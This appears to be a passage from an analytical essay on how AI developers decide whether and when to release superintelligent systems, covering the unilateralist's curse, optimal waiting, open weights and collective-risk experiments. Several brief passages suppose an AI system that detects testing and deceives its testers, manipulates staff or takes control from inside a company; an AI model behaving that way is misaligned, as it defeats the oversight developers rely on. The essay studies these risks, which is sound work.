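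If five developers pooled their evidence and acted on the average of their estimates, the typical error would shrink from 1 to about 0.45, and the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 1%. But they would have to show competitors their test results and probably some of how their systems work, and those details may be dangerous to spread. Pooling evidence to correct honest mistakes could also make a race worse, because in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that knew each other's capabilities usually took more risks. An outside evaluator who saw all five systems and passed on only the safety findings might avoid some of these problems. Even then, as Bostrom and colleagues admit, people often still disagree after a full briefing.

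A developer could instead raise its own threshold for acting. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, which presumably means they have seen worse signs than it has. For acts whose true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two developers should act only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more. With four developers, the threshold rises to 1. If five developers use a threshold of 1, the chance that one of them releases a system with V at −1 drops from 58% to 11%. A release worth +1 would still go ahead 97% of the time.

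A developer can learn from its rivals' restraint without exchanging secrets, but it has to know roughly how many of them could release and whether they have considered the question. If competitors haven't released a comparable system because they don't have one, their restraint is not evidence about the danger. A developer a year ahead of everyone else therefore can't learn anything from it, and that developer is the most likely to face the decision first.

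This reasoning can also undermine itself, as the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows. Suppose that 15 developers each get a favourable or an unfavourable signal, which is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable signal releases, a developer's choice matters only when the other 14 signals were all unfavourable, so it should hold back. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody releases, and the lack of a release no longer reveals anything about the others' signals. The solution is for each developer with a favourable signal to release at random, here with a probability of about 15%, though it is hard to imagine a board deciding that way. By the post's formulas, a harmful AI would then be released about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own signal, and a beneficial one would go unreleased about 18% of the time. A majority vote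 would make either mistake less than 2% of the time, so even perfectly rational developers do rather badly without talking to each other.

Ordinary people don't reason this way reliably. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from bidding experiments by Holt and Sherman. When winning was bad news about an item's value, the average bid was 3.78, although fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00. When losing was the bad news, people bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When neither outcome revealed anything about the value, they bid almost exactly the right amount. Their mistakes therefore came from failing to think about what winning or losing would imply, not from general recklessness. Experienced firms may do better, and the LessWrong post cites research that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. But those firms could learn from earlier auctions,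 while AI developers would have no earlier releases of a superintelligence to learn from.

The remaining remedy is for developers to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an authority or a vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the developer with the tallest chief executive decide, would reduce the risk for five developers to 16%, the same as for a single developer. A majority vote would reduce it to 3%, but the developers must be able to find each other, agree to be bound and believe that the others will comply. A single company can restore the original problem by building in secret or by ignoring the result of the vote. National laws help within a country, but the government most in favour of release then decides for all countries.

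Bostrom and colleagues also note that a vote among those able to act is biased towards action, because it leaves out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop. For superintelligence, the vote would exclude every company that declined to build it and nearly everyone who would have to live with the outcome. A developer could instead imagine how its competitors would vote, but it would have to guess their private views from statements meant for investors and regulators.

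In the same model, a more modest safeguard would help, and competitors could adopt it without communicating. Suppose each of the five companies needs approval from two people whose errors are independent, perhaps a manager and an outside reviewer bound to secrecy. Each company would then approve the harmful release 2.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one approves it would be 12%. A release worth +1 would still almost always happen, because one company's approval is enough. The reviewer has to be independent and free to refuse, which is difficult for someone the company pays.

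### Shared mistakes

The 58% figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they don't. They hire from the same pool of researchers, train their systems in similar ways and run many of the same tests, so a flaw in a popular test could mislead all of them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that real agents are likely to have overlapping information.

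To see how much this matters, split each developer's error into a part that all five share and a part of its own. A correlation of 0.5 means that the shared part accounts for half of the variance. With V still at −1, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | At least one of five releases | A majority favours release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 15% |
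| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Correlation between the developers' judgments weakens the curse, since five developers that think exactly alike act as one. But the risk never falls below the 16% for a single developer, and voting helps less because the votes increasingly repeat one opinion. In their notes, Bostrom and colleagues cite a finding that some correlation does not harm majority voting, but in this example a correlation of 0.5 more than triples the vote's error rate.

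A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post critical of the idea, sensibly concludes that people should form their opinions separately and act on them together. For AI developers, that would mean testing their systems in different ways before comparing conclusions. If they all used one standard test, they would agree more easily, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

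### Vetoes and mavericks

A group rule can also block a good release. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic member deciding. If V is +1 and any one of five developers can veto the release, it is blocked 58% of the time. A majority vote blocks it only 3% of the time, so the risk of losing a good release is a good argument against requiring unanimity but a weak one against majority voting.

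Having many actors helps when a good outcome needs only one of them to succeed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, urge the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as through cooperation. If one country or company finds a reliable method of alignment and shares it, everyone can use it, even if the others failed to find one.

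Bostrom and colleagues concede the harder objection, which is that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and that universal conformity might have done net harm. The critical LessWrong post adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of new ideas already hold people back. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, similarly suggests that people may conform enough by instinct, in which case a deliberate rule of conformity would make them conform too much.

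Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures, and that scientists today defer to authority much less than they once did. In 2013 they also suggested that centuries of separate gambles on science might amount to one large gamble that humans were lucky to win. These replies make the historical record less conclusive, but they don't show that conformity would have been better.

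The record is a poor guide to superintelligence because most of those mavericks could have done only limited damage if they had been wrong, and other people could have undone much of it. Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, is the exception, but he showed his independence by holding back. He is more like an engineer who refuses to ship a system than a company that ships one.

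Armstrong offers a better way to decide when the curse matters, by asking whether later checks could catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. The worry is greatest for extreme risks, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has no such stages. He puts future AI in all three categories. By the same reasoning, releasing a system to a few testers is less of a problem than publishing its weights, provided it can't escape the testers' control.

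A rule of conformity could also strengthen groups that already have too much power. In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of a cartel of Mafia bosses, where society is better off if each boss breaks ranks whenever he likes. A pact among the few leading AI companies to respect each other's judgement might prevent a disaster, but it might also keep out competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose it served.

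### Money and second chances

The model assumes developers make honest mistakes, but they also have money at stake. Suppose the prospect of profit raises every developer's estimate by 0.5. With V at −1 and independent errors, a single developer then releases 31% of the time instead of 16%, and at least one of five releases 84% of the time. If the five decide by majority vote, they release 17% of the time, about as often as one unbiased developer acting alone. Voting cancels out independent errors but not a bias that all the developers share.

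Bostrom and colleagues treat such bias as a separate problem from the curse. The two are distinct by definition, but a company could easily suffer from both. The obvious remedy is to give a vote to people with no stake in the release, though they would need to see secret test results to judge well and may have interests of their own. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate about publishing model weights.

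Developers may also disagree about what is good. The model leaves this out because it gives release a single true value, but the same arithmetic applies to people who welcome domination by a better mind. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of being led by such a person, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them is.

Time adds another difficulty because a developer can't take back published weights, even if releasing them was a mistake. But a developer that mistakenly holds back in March can still reconsider in June.

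How much this adds depends on what the developer does with its earlier evidence. Suppose each reconsideration brings fresh evidence with the same typical error. A developer that looked only at the latest evidence would have a 58% chance of releasing within five attempts, the same as the chance that at least one of five developers would release if each decided once. If it averaged all its evidence so far, its chance of ever releasing would be about 20%, up from 16% on the first attempt, because early signs of danger would be hard to outweigh. With five developers that each did this, the chance of a release would rise from 58% to about 67%. Most of the risk would then come at the first decision, unless developers discarded their old evidence. They might do so if new managers took over or if staff treated a new version of the system as a fresh case.

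### Open weights

Of all kinds of release, publishing a model's weights fits the theory best, because any developer with a capable model can do it alone and cannot undo it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours openness in proportion to demonstrated safety, notes that the lack of a widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence that open-weight models are safe. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) notes that excessive caution also has drawbacks.

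Companies disagreed about open models in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that developers of open models lose the ability to revoke access or update safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Critics quoted in the same article, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, replied that stricter scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. Two days later, Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) credited open software with giving American engineers a shared foundation to build on. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed the letter, with OpenAI among the later signatories, and that it argues closed models aren't inherently safe because people can breach or misuse them.

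The letter shows that many companies see benefits in open weights in general, which doesn't mean they want to publish a system that might dominate humans. But a norm against publishing such a system would have to bind every company able to build one, including any that thought it was safe.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows how well-meaning developers could disagree about whether to release the same model. The paper assumes that well-resourced attackers would take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of defenders would, so immediate release would help defenders more than it helped these attackers. But it would also help small-time attackers, who would otherwise have almost nothing, and nobody could recall the model. Commey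 compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

A developer that expects substitutes to arrive soon will see little harm in publishing, and once it publishes, the next developer can point to its model as a substitute. So the developer with the most optimistic estimate can change the situation for everyone else. Commey's argument for release is much weaker for a system that might dominate humans, because the argument assumes that defenders can use the system to protect themselves.

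## Theory: how long it is worth waiting

A developer with no rivals and an accurate view of the danger still has to decide when to release. Waiting makes sense if research in the meantime lowers the chance of a catastrophe. But during the wait, people will die of diseases the system might have cured, and everyone will remain exposed to wars, pandemics and other dangers it might have prevented.

### The waiting calculation

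Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system released today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that safety work halves this risk every two years, and that each year of delay loses 1% of the value of a safe release. A catastrophe would destroy all of that value.

In the first year the risk falls from 20% to about 14%, so the developer gains six points of value and pays one. Later years bring less, because there is less risk left to remove. If the risk is p and falls at a proportional rate r, another year of waiting saves about rp. Waiting stops being worthwhile when this equals the yearly cost of delay, c, so the developer should release at

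p = c / r

When the risk halves every two years, r is about 0.35. If c is 1%, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk falls to 2.9%, which takes about 5.6 years.

| Years waited | Risk at release | Lost to delay | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| 4 | 5% | 4% | 91% |
| 5.6 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 91.5% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 8% | 90.8% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 12% | 87.7% |

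A developer that waits either four or eight years does almost as well as one that picks the best moment, so it doesn't need to time the release precisely. It does much worse if it releases at once.

The answer depends much more on how fast the risk falls:

| Time for the risk to halve | Best wait | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 years | 1.4% |
| 2 years | 5.6 years | 2.9% |
| 5 years | 7.4 years | 7.2% |
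| 10 years | 4.7 years | 14.4% |
| 14 years or more | None | 20% |

The best wait is short if safety improves quickly, because the risk soon falls, and also if it improves very slowly, because the gain isn't worth the delay. If the risk doesn't fall at all, waiting has no benefit, and the developer must choose between releasing now and never releasing. A developer that says it is waiting for safety should therefore be able to name the work that is making the system safer.

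In the tables, the only loss from a catastrophe is the value that a safe release would have brought. If a catastrophe also does harm nine times as great as the benefit of success, as in the first example of this kind, the best wait in the two-year case rises from 5.6 years to about 12, and the risk at release drops to 0.3%. If the harm is 99 times as great, the best wait is about 19 years.

### What a year of delay costs

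The 1% in the example approximates the share of living people who die each year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. So 1% is roughly right if the value at stake is the lives of existing people and a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths.

Each year of delay loses a far smaller share of the total value if future people count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted them and, by his own later summary, showed that even very long delays to technology can in theory be best if they lower the risk to humanity's survival. Suppose the future could last a billion years and each year is worth the same. A year of delay then loses a billionth of the total. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every 20 years, a developer that puts the loss from delay at 1%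 a year should release at once, while one that puts it at a billionth should wait about 455 years.

But humanity also has to survive the wait. If something else has a 0.1% chance each year of ending human history, and a safe superintelligence would remove that danger, the 455-year wait shrinks to about 56 years. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) models this trade-off between the danger of launching and the dangers that build up beforehand. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who selfishly value their own survival should accept even more risk, because an individual is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is.

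The economist Charles Jones studied a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom describes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the answer is highly sensitive to how quickly people tire of extra consumption. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and its gains last after the planner switches it off. Another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose they start at six times. If every 10% rise in consumption is equally welcome, they reach ten times after 40 years, when the total risk of extinction is 33%. If a 10% rise is worth only half as much once consumption has doubled, they reach that point in four and a half years, with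 a total risk of about 4%.

Richer people have less use for more wealth and more to lose by dying, so they should become more careful. But when Jones assumes that AI also reduces death rates, the planner in his model tolerates much more risk, because longer life doesn't lose its appeal the way extra consumption does. The planner can also stop whenever the risk is no longer worth it, which nobody could do with a system that dominates humans.

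### Life expectancy and the surgery comparison

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves future generations out and asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

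(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When the developer can wait, Bostrom has it release once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and r, as before, the rate at which the risk falls. The LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets out the resulting waits, some of which are:

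| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20% and halves every two years, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 3.2 years instead of 5.6, and a 6.5% risk at launch.

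Much of that hurry comes from a simplification, the constant death rate of 2.5%. This rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that about 200 million people will die next year, three times the number in Bostrom's own introduction. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply with age. With a rate of 0.8% in the same formula, the wait in the halving example is 6.6 years. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait increases from eight months to about 11 years. These waits are slightly too long, since the people alive today would grow older in the meantime, but for short delays 0.8% is much more accurate than 2.5%.

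Bostrom tries several other changes to the model and concludes that long waits are best only under fairly special conditions. Some of his results, though, vary a great deal with the assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. So when the risk is high and progress is slow, which is when the developer most needs advice, the answer depends on guesses about how much people would enjoy life after the launch.

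These models have a larger gap for a developer that expects domination, because they count death as the catastrophe and leave out loss of control. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could, on his assumptions, be as high as 100%. A developer that was sure its system would rule humans, but expected it to keep them alive and healthy, would find no reason in this calculation to withhold it. Anyone who considers losing control of the future a terrible loss in itself has to add that loss separately.

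Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong objected to its moral starting point. One pointed out that existing people want more than long lives, including happy children and a world that doesn't end. Another argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complicated one. Another commenter defended it as close to how people behave, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. That is some evidence about how people would vote, but it doesn't settle whether a developer may ignore everyone who might be born later.

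### When waiting helps most

This section has so far assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready now and its risk starts at 20%. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The best pause is 1.3 years, because by then the risk is about 10% and five more years of work would only bring it down to about 8%. Bostrom therefore favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving fast until the system exists and pausing briefly before full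 deployment.

The rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and nobody has yet had such a system to measure them on. The best length of pause also depends on the death rate. If medicine sharply reduced deaths before the launch, a longer pause would be better, and Bostrom notes that specialised uses of the AI might achieve this without full deployment. If weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous in the meantime, a shorter pause would be better.

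A developer would also learn about its system while it waited. Bostrom adds tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario above, if the developer starts with no idea how dangerous its system is, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When the middle period of research goes twice as fast, testing instead lets the developer launch two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk.

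Bostrom's tests get harder to pass as the system gets more dangerous, but Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a reason to expect them to get easier. A system that knows it is being tested and can deceive its testers can hide what it is able to do. The developer would then have to know the system was honest before trusting the results, but honesty is a large part of what the developer was testing for. If such a system kept passing, the developer might shorten the wait when it should lengthen it.

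### Who may take the risk for everyone

Each of these calculations produces a risk at which somebody should release the AI, but none determines who has the right to accept that risk. In the first example it was 2.9%, or about 230 million deaths on average among eight billion people.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a drawbridge that is starting to rise. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this to the decision facing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He grants that an AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but many more lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability, and the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asked for consent.

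Häggström then considers what risk would be acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average. He takes this very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of up to 2%, because advanced AI might save people from other dangers. He calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström doesn't give his own, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits.

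Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carries a new, independent 2% risk, the chance that humanity survives 35 releases is slightly under one half. Bostrom instead models a single launch, after which the danger is over. Häggström's calculation fits the present better, because companies release one model after another, but it would no longer apply if a safe superintelligence could protect people from later ones.

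Häggström argues that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't transfer to AI. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, no large project would ever go ahead. If people can't refuse, it is wrong to call it informed consent, according to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites. Häggström's alternative is collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither condition is met.

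The surgery comparison supports counting the benefits of superintelligence along with the dangers, whereas Häggström's taxi comparison, with only five minutes to gain, makes those benefits look trivial. But the surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because the surgeon in Bostrom's story operates on a patient who agreed. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that one can study the trade-offs for different people's interests regardless of who ends up deciding.

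Those interests differ a lot. If the risk is the 20% that halves every two years, then by Bostrom's formula a sick person with a 10% chance of dying each year should want the launch at once, while a healthy young adult with a 0.1% chance should want to wait well over ten years. A vote could settle on a date between them. Many people would still face a risk they had voted against, but they would have a say, which they don't have when a company decides. A developer with no rival would find it hard to argue that there is no time for a vote.

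### Spending a lead

A developer with a rival can wait only as long as its lead lasts, unless it is willing to come second. Bostrom considers using up a lead one of the less harmful kinds of pause. It needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban. It would also be short, since he estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead. In the halving example, six months of waiting would reduce a 20% risk only to about 17%.

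Rivals rarely announce when they will catch up. Suppose that this one could release at any moment, after five years on average, and that its system has a 30% risk. Because the rival's system is riskier, even a developer that doesn't care who wins should cut its wait from 5.6 years to 1.3, which raises its own risk at release from 2.9% to 13%. If the rival would release after two years on average, the best wait is two months. But if the rival's system would always be exactly as safe as the developer's, a developer that doesn't care who wins should still wait the full 5.6 years.

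A developer with a short lead has to choose when to use it. With a six-month lead, a starting risk of 20% and the research speeds from Bostrom's scenario, a developer that saves the whole lead until the system exists can reduce the risk to about 13%. If it has already used four months on an earlier pause, when research was cutting the risk by only 10% a year, it ends up at about 16%. Bostrom also worries that if people pause early and nothing happens, they will decide that the pause was pointless and be less willing to stop again. He has similar worries about public calls to slow the whole industry.

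But a pause can also come too late. Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after the system exists and before full deployment, when the developer's own staff are already working with it. Häggström points out that testers need access to a model, and that a model skilled at manipulation could start by manipulating them. If the system can take control from inside the company, the developer would be using up its lead after the danger had begun.

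A developer can save its lead for the right moment only if it can recognise that moment. Häggström argues that "no one knows in advance when the real deal is", so a cautious developer should assume it is now. A developer that followed this literally would pause at every new model and would probably have no lead left when the dangerous one came.

The disagreement is partly about how much warning to expect. Suppose the developer sees no clear signs of danger in its current model but gives it a 20% chance of being the dangerous one, and otherwise expects the danger in a later model. If it uses its lead to pause now, the pause helps in that 20% of cases. If it saves the lead for a later pause, the pause helps only if the dangerous model comes later and the developer recognises it in time. Saving the lead is better if the chance of recognising the dangerous model in time is above 25%. A developer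 may not be able to claim even a 25% chance if a clever system could fool its tests. If the developer instead gives the current model an even chance of being the dangerous one, it should pause now, however good it expects later warnings to be.

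## Experiments and simulation games on shared catastrophe

A developer that saves its lead for the right moment has to stop short of a danger without knowing exactly where it lies, while trusting its rivals to do the same. The models rely on assumptions about how people would behave in that position, but experimenters can put groups of people in a small version of it, with real money, and count how many hold back.

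### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave them €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they might lose that money too, with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

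| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money per student if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. At a 10% risk, groups that failed did better by taking the gamble, and at 50% the two options were worth the same. Paying was clearly better for the group only at 90%, when it left each student with €20 rather than an average of €4. The students responded to the size of the risk, much as the formula for a developer without a rival would suggest. But even at 90%, half the groups fell short, most of them narrowly, although everyone could see the danger and nobody wanted it.

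The game is more forgiving than AI development in one respect, because a student could make up for a stingy one by paying €4 a round. If one of five developers releases a system able to dominate everyone, the other four can't make up for it by being careful.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's students knew exactly how much money they needed. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know the amount, using 400 students in groups of ten at the University of Magdeburg.

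Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they couldn't spend. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. To avoid this loss, the students had to buy all the cheap chips and half the expensive ones, which cost €6 per student. Before buying, they proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

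In some groups the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. In others the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set it after the students had bought their chips. A fourth set of groups faced both kinds of uncertainty.

| What the students didn't know | Average chips bought by a group | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 avoided the loss |
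| Size of the loss | 156 | 10 avoided it |
| Threshold | 77 | 9 certain to lose, 1 with a 93% chance |
| Both | 80 | 7 certain to lose, 3 with chances of 80% to 91% |

Cooperation collapsed when the students didn't know the threshold for disaster, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm. Students who didn't know the threshold still recognised the danger. They proposed higher targets than the other groups did and pledged an average of 15.8 chips each, but then bought fewer than eight.

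The payoffs explain this. With the threshold at exactly 150, a student who dropped out of a group that was on course to succeed would save €6 and lose more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the whole group. Each student would have ended up with €30 if everyone had bought all their chips and €20 if everyone had bought only the cheap ones, but no individual had a selfish reason to buy the expensive ones.

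For a developer, restraint means not releasing a more capable system. A developer that knows its next system would dominate humans is like a student who knows the threshold, because its next release decides the outcome. If the dangerous level could lie anywhere in a long series of models, each release adds only a little to everyone's risk, and the developer keeps the revenue. Developers who don't know which model would be dangerous might sincerely endorse caution in public, as the students did in their proposals, and still release one model after another.

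The students in this experiment never heard that it was about climate change, and Barrett and Dannenberg consider the results equally applicable to other thresholds, such as those for space debris or antibiotic resistance. But AI differs from these because a developer may expect a reward for reaching the threshold first, whereas no student earned extra for pushing the group over it. The students also all knew that crossing the threshold meant a loss, although its size varied. Developers who disagree about whether rule by an AI would be bad at all agree on less than these students did.

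Even with a known threshold, a single person could ruin the result. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, with 200 members in total, two failed, each because one member bought far fewer chips than promised. Developers who all knew exactly which system was dangerous would be just as vulnerable to one member of the group.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. Their theory predicts that cooperation can hold as long as the range is narrower than

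X / (c − b)

where X is the loss from disaster, c the cost of an expensive chip and b what each chip pays its buyer. With a loss of €15, a cost of €1 and a payment of €0.05, the dividing line is 15.8 chips. Inside that line, an expensive chip repays the person who buys it as long as everyone else does their part.

| Range of the threshold | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Result in ten groups | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
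|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 avoided it for certain, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None avoided it, though 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups. If so, only the three ranges in between provide new evidence, and it fits the theory well. A small increase in uncertainty, from a range of ten chips to one of 20, was enough that no group succeeded. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made people more honest about their pledges but did not help any group avoid catastrophe.

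That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better tests of AI models will gradually produce more restraint, because tests could become much more accurate and still leave developers too uncertain for mutual restraint to be stable. The formula is more encouraging about large losses, because the dividing line moves outward as the loss grows. If disaster had cost each student €150, with everything else the same, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and even the widest range would have fallen inside it. Developers who expect to lose everything might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty. But the theory shows only that mutual restraint would then be stable. Groups in which nobody buys any chips are stable too, and no experiment can put a student's whole future at stake to see which would happen.

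*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes earlier experiments in which people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none. Warnings that some level of AI capability would be disastrous may therefore produce a little caution even if nobody can name the level.

Talking helps in some conditions. Barrett and Dannenberg think groups that can communicate will almost always avoid crossing a known threshold, which may be why their groups did better than Milinski's, who couldn't exchange pledges. In another collective-risk experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players then kept contributing even when the group had fallen behind, but committed free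 riders ignored the messages. If AI developers behaved the same way, talks would help companies already inclined to wait but would have little effect on a company that wasn't.

Common limits on capability would give developers a known line in place of an unknown one. But passing an agreed line doesn't bring disaster by itself, so something else has to deter developers from passing it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, so each country has a selfish reason to join as long as the others do.

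### People playing an AI race

The chip experiments leave out competition for a prize. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put it at the centre. They matched participants in pairs, and in each round both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move took them one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more at once:

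| Own move | Pay if the rival plays safe | Pay if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, or the two split it if they were level. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

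Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction before the experiment that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People who were more willing to take risks in a separate test didn't play unsafe significantly more often either.

A calculation suggests why the change in risk mattered so little. The prize in this game is 100, according to a later study that reproduced it. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 each. A player who makes a single unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize and runs only one ninth of the maximum risk. That player's expected payoff is about 103 when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%. In both cases, a player gains a lot by being slightly less careful than a careful rival.

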